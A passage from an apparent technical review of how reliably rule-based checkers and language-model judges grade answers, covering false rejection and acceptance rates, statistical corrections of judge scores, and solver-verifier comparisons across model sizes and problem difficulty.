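| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
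|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The clear gains are on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. The other results are mixed, and some differences are tiny. The AMC percentages are consistent with a test of 83 questions, so the first model's drop there amounts to one question. The models in this experiment were also trained on problems known to produce false rejections, so the benefit from training on an ordinary dataset is probably smaller.

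The grading also complicates the comparison. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, but Prime Verifier graded the other three benchmarks. TinyV rewards answers in formats that Prime Verifier rejects, so a model trained with TinyV could improve without scoring higher on those three.

Leaving hard-to-check problems out of training would avoid many false rejections, but it also seems to lower performance. Models trained on a dataset of easily checked answers scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, below the models trained on harder-to-check problems with Prime Verifier alone.

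### Rewrites that must be correct

The relabelling in *TinyV* relies on language models to decide which answers are equivalent. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or using a different typesetting command for the same fraction. Any checker that rejects such a rewrite has made a false rejection, so nobody needs to label the rewrites. Other rewrites did change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, and accepting one of those is a false acceptance.

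The audit covered four configurations of rule-based checkers and produced 307,420 verdicts. Two configurations used Math-Verify, a widely used library, with one set up to read LaTeX and the other to read plain expressions. The third was a text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, and the fourth was a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra.

| Configuration | Accepted, of the rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 equivalent rewrites |
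|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math normaliser | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

Xin's headline range of 53.8% to 95.2% excludes the kinds of rewrite that a configuration was not designed to handle. The last column adds these back using Xin's counts. The normaliser then loses its lead because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. The first column is fairer to the checkers' developers, but the last is more relevant to someone using a checker to grade answers of every kind.

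Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the counted failures for Math-Verify in its LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in its other configuration. For example, a fraction passed on its own but failed when followed by a full stop. Xin concludes that the main problem is text clean-up rather than difficult mathematical grammar, which would make it easy to fix.

The 93% figure is less informative than it looks, because half of all the equivalent rewrites were changes to whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected rewritten sets about as often (37.5%) as these changes (37.2%), but sets made up less of the test. Because real models don't produce these variants equally often, as Xin acknowledges, the audit can't give the false rejection rate on real answers. Its results also aren't necessarily a lower bound on that rate, although Xin suggests they are.

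The cascade rejected none of the equivalent rewrites it could process. On the other 12.7%, it crashed or otherwise returned no verdict. A training system that gives zero reward for a crash would treat these cases as rejections, but fixing them requires repairing the parser, not the equality test.

The cascade also accepted some wrong answers that were off by one. Its numerical comparison allows a relative error of 0.01%, which covers a difference of one when the reference is 10,000 or more. The false acceptance rate on these answers averaged 16.0%, but it was 0% for references below 10,000 and 100% for the rest.

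About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moved slightly ahead of the normaliser. The spread of about 31 points is still large enough that a benchmark score means little unless the developer reports the checker and its setup.

### Correcting a judge's score

Language models avoid many of these formatting problems, but they make other mistakes. When a language model grades a benchmark, papers usually call it a judge and report the share of answers it accepts as the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects this score with a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

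The raw score is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FAR, as in Collot and colleagues' argument for J, with p as the solver's true accuracy. Collecting the terms in p turns this into FAR + p × J, so

p = (raw score − FAR) / J

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the solver is right half the time. The raw score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. The correction gives (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 50%, the solver's true accuracy.

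The same judge underrates strong solvers. A solver that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, because the judge makes more false rejections than false acceptances on its answers. The two kinds of mistake cancel when the solver's true accuracy is FAR / (FAR + FRR), which is 75% for this judge.

#### What the calibration labels add

The error rates are usually unknown, so people label a sample of answers by hand and researchers compare the judge's verdicts with these calibration labels. The corrected score then has three sources of uncertainty: the n answers in the test, the m₁ correct answers used to estimate the TPR and the m₀ wrong answers used to estimate the FAR. Its standard error is approximately

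(1 / J) × √[raw(1 − raw)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × FAR(1 − FAR)/m₀]

Lee and colleagues make small adjustments for limited samples. In their simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based only on the raw score almost never contained it, except when the true accuracy was near the point where the judge's errors cancel out.

For the example judge, suppose people label 200 answers, 100 of them correct. The table compares several ways to estimate the solver's accuracy.

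| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score on 1,000 answers | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Corrected score on 1,000 answers | 50% | ±10.3 points |
| Corrected score on unlimited answers | 50% | ±8.9 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ on unlimited answers | 50% | ±5.5 points |

The raw score has the narrowest margin of error but is wrong. The correction removes the bias, but the result is less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge and counts how many of the 200 labelled answers are correct (assuming they are a random sample). Collecting more verdicts from the judge doesn't solve this, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error rates.

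When a solver is right half the time and a judge's two error rates are equal, the corrected score beats the human labels alone only if those rates are below about 15%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. None was accurate enough to give the corrected score an advantage at any true win rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

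The last row uses prediction-powered inference (PPI), which takes the judge's average score and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the labelled sample. PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the labels poorly, so a bad judge helps little but doesn't make the estimate much worse than one based on the human labels alone.

PPI assumes that the labelled answers are representative of the test, while the corrected-score formula assumes that the judge's two error rates are the same in both samples. If 75% of the labelled answers are correct but only 50% of the test answers are, the example judge's errors cancel in the labelled sample, so ordinary PPI makes no correction and reports 60%. The corrected-score formula still gives 50% if the error rates match. They may not match when the labelled answers come from a different solver,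 since Zhou and colleagues and Iyengar both found that wrong answers from stronger solvers are harder to reject.

Both approaches also treat the human labels as correct. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), which compared two correction methods on four text datasets, notes that expert labels can be noisy too. If experts disagree about whether a rounded answer is correct, the corrected score reflects whatever they decide.

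### Comparing two models

Developers often care more about which of two models is better than about either one's exact accuracy. Collot and colleagues' argument for comparing models by their raw scores depends on the judge having the same error rates for both. If the error rates differ, the raw scores can rank the worse model higher.

For example, two models are both right 70% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of the correct answers from each. It accepts 30% of the first model's wrong answers and 40% of the second's. Their raw scores are 65% and 68%. If researchers measure the judge's error rates on the first model and apply them to both, the corrected scores are 70% and 76%. The correction divides by J, which is 0.5 here, so it doubles the false difference from 3 points to 6.

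*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much worse case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
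| Corrected, same error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The usual correction made a wrong result more extreme. Measuring the error rates separately removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner but roughly tripled its lead.

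Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its interval. This would have exposed the problem with the biology comparison, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the error rates match. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, yet the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

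High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can exactly reverse the order of models that are better than it is. For example, a judge might answer 100 yes/no questions itself, get 80 right, and accept exactly the answers that match its own. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge rejects these extra correct answers and accepts every wrong answer from the models, because it chose the same wrong option. Model A is 85% accurate but scores 95%, while model B is 95% accurate but scores 85%.

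In this example the judge's false rejection rate is 6% for model A and 16% for model B, although the judge hasn't changed. Real models don't improve so neatly, but Dorner and colleagues found that using Llama-3 70B as the judge substantially reordered the top ten models on the MMLU benchmark. Without further assumptions, a judge's 95% agreement with the human labels guarantees the right order only for models more than 10 points apart.

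### How many human labels a judge can save

The worked example with PPI++ stretches 200 human labels to the value of about 320. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for accept-or-reject verdicts, no unbiased method can do better with labels chosen at random. Even with unlimited verdicts, the most a judge can multiply the value of the labels by is

1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = J² × p(1 − p) / [raw(1 − raw)]

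Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the example judge, ρ² is 0.375, so the multiplier is 1.6.

They then prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the solver is right. In that case, 1,000 human labels plus any number of the judge's verdicts are worth at most 2,000 human labels.

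Suppose a solver gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge makes 100 mistakes. The mistakes do the least damage if the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 correct ones. Half its rejections are still mistakes, and the multiplier is 1.8. If the mistakes are all false acceptances instead, the judge accepts every answer, so its verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The example judge falls between these cases when it grades this solver, with a multiplier of about 1.3.

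The limit held up well in experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses. With accept-or-reject verdicts, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when strong judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It often stayed well below 2 even when the judge was somewhat better than the solver.

The assumption about the judge's accuracy is the easiest one to avoid. A reference answer or an executed test makes checking easier than solving, so a judge that has one may be much more accurate than the solver. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the solver, the limit rises from 2 to 4. The result therefore applies best to a judge that has to work out the answer itself, and has little bearing on verification with a strong grounding signal.

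Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes/no verdict helped a little in the experiments. The proof for this case covers only PPI and assumes a condition on the judge's calibrated accuracy. Choosing more carefully which answers to label may also help, for example by sampling separately from groups of answers on which the judge is more or less reliable. In the tests, this rarely gave more than a twofold gain over sampling from the same groups without a judge.

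Another way around the theorem is to allow the estimate to be biased. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the solver's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range based on the human labels. This can introduce some bias, but it stops a few unusual labels from producing an implausible estimate. Letting the error rates also vary with the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. If this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many, so human labels are still needed.

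Paying for a better judge may be simpler than correcting a cheap one for bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies judges that compare items in pairs to find the best few. Correcting for the judge's bias raised the score for finding the top five from 0.61 to 0.85. A corrected cheap judge cost less than a frontier model for most levels of accuracy, but the frontier model found every top item for about $0.42.

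### Labels in the judge's prompt

Every correction described here assumes that the judge behaves the same way during calibration and testing. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) shows that a small change to the prompt can break this assumption. The paper's judge, Llama 3.1 8B, checked answers to questions about videos against reference answers. Its prompt included four worked examples, each with a verdict of "Yes" or "No".

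Ahmad and colleagues kept 200 answers fixed for each of two datasets and changed only the examples. Two people labelled every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements. On the NExT-QA dataset, 56.5% of the answers were labelled acceptable. The error rates below are calculated from the study's reported counts.

| "Yes" verdicts among the four examples | Answers accepted | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
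|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 27% | 38% |
| 2, first set | 55.5% | 37% | 46% |
| 2, second set | 55.0% | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 6% | 76% |

With three "Yes" examples, the judge rejects few correct answers, but it also accepts three-quarters of the wrong ones, which measuring false rejection alone would miss. Its J of 0.18 is about half what it was with one "Yes" example. On the second dataset, MSVD-QA, three "Yes" examples raised acceptance to 83.0%, compared with 63.5% for the human labels. Three "No" examples produced no comparable drop in acceptance on either dataset.

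Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so "Yes" examples push it further while "No" examples first have to overcome that tendency. They could have tested this by recording the judge's probabilities for the two verdicts, but they didn't. With balanced prompts, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers on NExT-QA than the human labelers did, which gives the idea little support.

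The one-directional pattern needs more testing because it comes from one judge and one set of examples skewed each way. The set with three "Yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types. In prompts with a single example, acceptance was 5 to 7 points higher on average when that example was a "Yes", which gives the pattern some further support. A prompt with four "No" examples might still make the judge stricter.

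The acceptance rate alone would also not have shown how poorly the judge performed under a balanced prompt. In the first balanced set, the judge was wrong about 82 of the 200 answers, but it accepted almost exactly the same share as the human labellers did because its 40 false acceptances and 42 false rejections nearly cancelled out.

Calibration labels collected with one prompt can't safely be used with another. If researchers measured the judge's error rates with the one-"Yes" prompt and then graded the same answers with the three-"Yes" prompt, the correction formula would give a solver accuracy of 135%.

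## Controlled comparisons across model sizes and problem difficulty

A verifier's error rates also depend on the solver and the problem. To separate these influences, Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models in every pairing of solver and verifier, on problems whose difficulty they had measured beforehand.

The 15 models are GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, which have between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. All 15 date from 2024 or 2025. The problems come from 12 benchmarks and cover mathematics (2,347 problems), college-level knowledge (1,196 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro) and reasoning in ordinary language (901 questions).

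Every model attempted every problem 64 times. A model's solving ability on a problem is the share of its attempts that were correct. The average of that share over all 15 models measures how easy the problem is, so "hard" means hard for these models. The researchers gave the verifiers eight attempts from each set of 64, with four correct and four wrong where possible. The verifiers read the full solution but had no reference answer, and they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

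### False rejection rises with difficulty

Zhou and colleagues split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. Verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of correct answers as the problems became easier, in all three subject areas and across model families. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. Two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering also accepted more correct answers on easier problems, but they caught more errors on those problems too.

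The proposed explanation is that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is more often wrong, so it rejects a correct answer because it doesn't match.

A simple model shows what this strategy would do by itself. Suppose a verifier solves a problem correctly with probability q and accepts only answers that match its own. When its own answer is wrong, it matches a wrong answer from the solver with probability m. Then

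False rejection rate = 1 − q

False acceptance rate = (1 − q) × m

Open-ended mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so m, the chance that the verifier's wrong answer matches the generator's, is small unless the two models share mistakes. Difficulty therefore mainly raises false rejection. With three answer options, m is about one half. A verifier that always solved such questions incorrectly would reject every correct answer and only half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on hard language-reasoning questions, some of which have three options. They did not find it on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and for which the same calculation gives 44%.

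They also tested the explanation directly by using GPT-4.1-mini to read the reasoning behind GPT-4o's verdicts on a sample of 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty. In 39.1% of the false rejections in the hard set, GPT-4o's own solution contained a mistake.

That makes the mechanism common, but it leaves about 61% of those false rejections unexplained. GPT-4.1-mini may have missed some mistakes. The labels are another likely cause, because they depend only on the final answer, so the study counts a justified objection to the reasoning behind a correct answer as a false rejection. Lucky guesses and flawed arguments probably make up a larger share of the correct answers to hard problems, especially multiple-choice ones. The analysis also doesn't report how often GPT-4o's own solution contained a mistake when it accepted a correct answer, so it's hard to tell how many of the mistakes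 caused the rejection.

### Stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch

The solver's ability mostly affected false acceptance. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Acceptance of correct answers was mostly above 70% whatever the solver and rose slightly for stronger solvers.

This drop makes the verifier nearly useless. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 3.1 when Llama-3.1-8B is the solver and 1.2 when Qwen3-32B is. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a factor of 1.2 means that about 92% of the accepted answers are correct.

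Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of mistakes solvers make. Weak solvers contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic errors or never state a final answer. Strong solvers may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later in the solution looks wrong. In an analysis of 98,782 wrong responses, superficial errors became less frequent as solver ability increased.

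This finding also shows that verifiers do more than solve the problem and compare answers. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted only answers that matched its own, it would have had to make the same mistake as Qwen3-32B at least 83% of the time to accept 83% of that model's wrong answers. It seems more likely that the candidate's reasoning often leads it to accept a wrong answer. The two models come from the same developer, so shared mistakes may still contribute, but the trend held for nearly all the verifiers.

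Errors in the labels could exaggerate the effect. Suppose 2% of correct answers are labelled wrong. If a solver gets 300 of 1,000 answers right, 6 of the 706 answers labelled wrong are really correct. If it gets 900 right, 18 of the 118 are really correct, or 15%. A perfect verifier would accept these mislabelled answers, so it would appear to miss a larger share of the stronger solver's errors. To compare solvers on the same problems, the study kept only those on which every solver had given at least one answer labelled wrong. Problems with a faulty reference answer easily meet that condition, and the study's second check of rejected answers can't correct a wrong reference answer. Label errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since Iyengar saw the same trend in code.

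### When a more capable verifier helps

Averaged over all problems, verifiers that were better at solving were also better at verifying, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship looked quite different at each level of difficulty.

| Average solving rate on the problem | How balanced accuracy changed with the verifier's solving ability |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Mathematics levelled off at about 65% after early gains; the other subjects stayed flat |
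| 40–50% (medium) | Rose steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | Rose steadily until the verifier solved about 90% of the problems, then steeply |

Even on medium problems, the benefit was modest in absolute terms. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of them and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while a model that solved about 50% had a balanced accuracy of roughly 70%. This large difference in solving ability corresponded to a difference in J of only about 0.1.

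On mathematics problems with an average solving rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verification requires a threshold level of solving ability, which none of their models reached on these problems. That's plausible, but it doesn't follow from the solve-and-compare mechanism. With m close to zero, balanced accuracy under that mechanism would be 70% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80% for Qwen3-32B. Something else must have cancelled Qwen3-32B's advantage, possibly a greater tendency to accept wrong answers.

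The plateau may also be specific to these models rather than to hard problems in general. A newer model that solves nearly all of the study's "hard" problems would be outside the range the experiment tested. However, the authors repeated the analyses of difficulty and solver strength with Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, and found the same trends.

On the easiest mathematics problems, those with an average solving rate above 90%, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost every problem, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. A model that can solve a problem may still accept a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

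These patterns affect how much filtering answers helps. With GPT-4o as the verifier, filtering reduced Gemma-2-27B's lead over Gemma-2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5 on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. This reduction was unusually large; over whole subject areas, the lead mostly shrank by 30–50%. The gap narrowed because GPT-4o could recognise more of the smaller model's errors.

Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier made little difference when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the solver was strong. Neither verifier helped much in these cases. The verifier gain was about 10 points at most, so the small difference is not in itself a reason to use the cheaper one.

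### Parameter count and solving ability

The grid study plots verification against solving ability rather than size, and a larger model is not always a better solver. Qwen3-32B solved more of the hard problems than Qwen2.5-72B, with fewer than half as many parameters. Even a far smaller model can solve about as many problems as a large one. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 difficult mathematics questions to 35 models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 71.7% of them, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 71.9% and Llama-3.1-70B solved 53.1%.

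Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes some of these differences. *HALLMARK* (2026) did this for spotting fabricated citations, using Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and keeping the prompt, provider and settings the same. Size didn't help, and for all four models the correlation between verdicts and truth was close to zero, although their median stated confidence was 95%. The 4-billion-parameter model flagged 95.9% of all entries as fabricated, and the 14-billion one flagged 98.5%.

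The models had no search tool and had to rely on memory, and even the larger ones evidently didn't remember enough papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better under the same conditions, flagging 86.6% of the fabricated citations, but it also flagged 44.4% of the genuine ones. Because the task depended on recall, the result is weak evidence about mathematics, where missing facts are rarely the obstacle.

Other evidence on size is mixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was better at checking its own answers than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was not similarly reliable to the 7-billion Qwen. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models and found that false rejection falls as model size increases, but false acceptance does not (see the next section).

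Larger models are often better solvers, so a correlation between verifier reliability and model size may reflect solving ability. The grid supports choosing a verifier by how well it solves problems of the relevant difficulty, and gives little reason to prefer a larger model that solves no more of them.

### When a stronger verifier beats a vote

Majority voting is the natural alternative to a verifier when a solver has already produced several answers. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) worked out how reliable a verdict has to be before it should overrule the vote.

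Small solvers with 4 to 12 billion parameters provided four answers per problem. On a development set from GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time, one with two votes 51.1% and one with a single vote 9.7%. The odds of being correct are therefore about 3.5 to 1 for a three-vote answer and 0.11 to 1 for a single-vote answer. To overturn a 3–1 majority, a verdict in favour of the single-vote answer must have a likelihood ratio above 32. The threshold is about 10 when the other votes are split 2–1, and 1 when the verdict only has to break a tie.

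The solvers' verdicts on their own answers were far too weak. When a solver judged its answer sound, the likelihood ratio was 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500. The ratios below come from giving the same prompt to gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model released in 2025. In each benchmark, half the problems are original and half are versions with one condition changed. JEEBench contains questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

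| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate of gpt-oss-120b | 13.3% | 39.2% | 75.0% |
| False acceptance rate | 1.8% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 47.5 | 11.8 | 48.9 |
| Accuracy of majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Accuracy after the solver checks itself | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Accuracy after gpt-oss-120b checks | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
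| Accuracy with free-form judging by gpt-oss-120b | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Share of problems with a correct answer among the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The false acceptance rates in the table are calculated from the likelihood ratios and the reported rates at which verifiers accept correct answers. As the benchmarks get harder, gpt-oss-120b rejects far more correct answers, as the grid study would lead us to expect, but its acceptance of an answer is still good evidence that the answer is correct. On JEEBench it rejects three-quarters of the correct answers, yet using it still improves on the majority vote because the system keeps the majority answer whenever the verifier accepts nothing.

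Much of this false rejection on hard problems comes from the prompt, which required the verifier to quote every fact a solution relied on and confirm every condition before accepting it. In free-form judging, the same model read the same answers, reasoned without a required structure and named the best one or none. This corrected 98 wrong majority answers on JEEBench and spoiled no correct ones, while the structured check corrected 28 and spoiled 1. Agrawal and colleagues could not find out why the structured check did so badly.

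One of the failed self-checks involved a problem in which a customer pays $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The solver quoted this condition word for word while checking its answer, then approved a formula that applied the charge to every mowing.

The experiment doesn't fully support the title's claim about strength. gpt-oss-120b is larger than the solvers, comes from a different family and was trained to reason, and Agrawal and colleagues say they can't tell which difference matters. They also did not measure how often it solves the original problems directly. If it solves more of them than the best selection method does, anyone who can run it should ask it for the answer instead.

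The verifier, gpt-oss-120b, also helped select the altered problems and had solved all of those selected. This overlap doesn't explain the result, because the structured check still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points over voting on the original problems alone. The experiment did not compare the extra check with drawing more samples with the same amount of compute.

The solvers here are models from 2024 and 2025, chosen because they often produce a correct answer that loses the vote. Larger solvers left only about 2 points to gain on GSM8K. When all four samples agree, voting and verification return the same answer, and on JEEBench 46.2% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

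### A matrix of newer verifiers

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) built a similar matrix with eight models, including some from 2026. Each model judged the other seven models' answers on up to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, which gave 56 pairs and 413,562 usable verdicts. The verifier received the question, the options and the solver's choice, but not the solver's reasoning.

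Most verifiers accepted a large share of correct answers, but several also accepted many wrong ones. Overall agreement with the labels hid this problem. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but a verifier that accepted every answer would have scored 80.5%, because GPT-5.5 was right that often.

For each pair, Choi and colleagues divided the number of human labels needed to measure the solver's accuracy directly by the number needed to calibrate the verifier and correct its score. For Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, this ratio was 0.25, so calibration would take four times as many labels as direct measurement. Together with the two accuracy figures, the ratio implies that Sonnet 5 accepted more than 90% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and more than half of its wrong ones.

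Sonnet 5 may have accepted GPT-5.5's wrong answers because it made the same mistakes. GPT-5.5's reasoning can't have persuaded it, because it saw only the chosen option. Sonnet 5 got about 13% of the questions wrong itself, and the wrong answers it accepted from GPT-5.5 amount to at least 10% of all questions. If it was solving each question and comparing answers, most of its own errors must have matched GPT-5.5's. Faulty reference answers would create the same pattern, since two capable models would then agree on an answer that the benchmark marks as wrong.

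The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, with 89% accuracy and a ratio of 1.45. This fits the grid study's finding that a weak solver's errors are easier to catch. Only six of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images to the questions, no pair did. GPT-5.5 falsely rejected 15.6% of the correct answers there and accepted 40.2% of the wrong ones.

The matrix isolates the effect of model size no better than the grid does, because the models also differ in developer, training and release date. It does show that some newer verifiers still have high false acceptance rates. The solvers had to answer in a short structured format with a justification of at most 30 words, so they may have been less accurate than they would be with room to reason.

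### Verifiers that lean towards rejection

Most verifiers in the MMLU-Pro matrix lean towards acceptance, as do most of those in Gupta and Joshi's review. One exception in that review is AceMath-7B-RM, which rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that two general-purpose models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 (without extended reasoning), also leaned towards acceptance when judging solutions to 2,000 mathematics questions without reference answers.

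| Verifier | Solver | Precision | Correct answers accepted (recall) | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 98.0% | 79.2% | 20.8% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-3-12B | 98.4% | 79.7% | 20.3% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.5% | 62.2% | 37.8% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemma-3-12B | 93.8% | 54.1% | 45.9% | 6.5% |

The false acceptance rates follow from the reported precision, recall and accuracy, which also imply that about 64% of the solutions were correct. GPT-5-mini had a precision of 98%, but about 27% of the answers it rejected from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-3-12B, that share was nearly half.

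Li and colleagues suggest that the verifiers may be rejecting solutions that contain minor errors but reach the right final answer. If so, some of the false rejections are disagreements about what "correct" means, as in the grid study, but Li and colleagues didn't check how many.

GPT-5-mini has lower error rates of both kinds than DeepSeek-V3.2, so a stricter threshold alone doesn't explain the difference. But the models come from different developers, and one ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so the comparison can't show whether size mattered.

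### Tests at known mechanical limits

The best evidence on current frontier models comes from a related task, in which models judge a problem's specification rather than another model's answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems in October 2026 and recorded whether they noticed that some of the designs were physically impossible. Accepting an impossible design resembles a false acceptance, and refusing a possible one resembles a false rejection.

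One set of problems was about a steel beam that collapses above a certain load, and the other was about a turbine disk that bursts above a certain speed. Two independent computer methods calculated each limit, so the labels don't depend on human or model judgment. The researchers then set the stated load or speed a known percentage above or below the limit. In the main experiment, the models had to calculate several quantities and mark the whole problem as "solved" or "cannot solve". The researchers did not tell the models in the prompt that some problems were impossible.

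| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Possible designs refused (of 38) | Calls with no answer (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
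| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When a design is impossible, a call that returns no answer counts as a failure to reject it. This explains most of Gemini 4 Argon's poor score on beams, since the model returned no answer for 15 of the 20.

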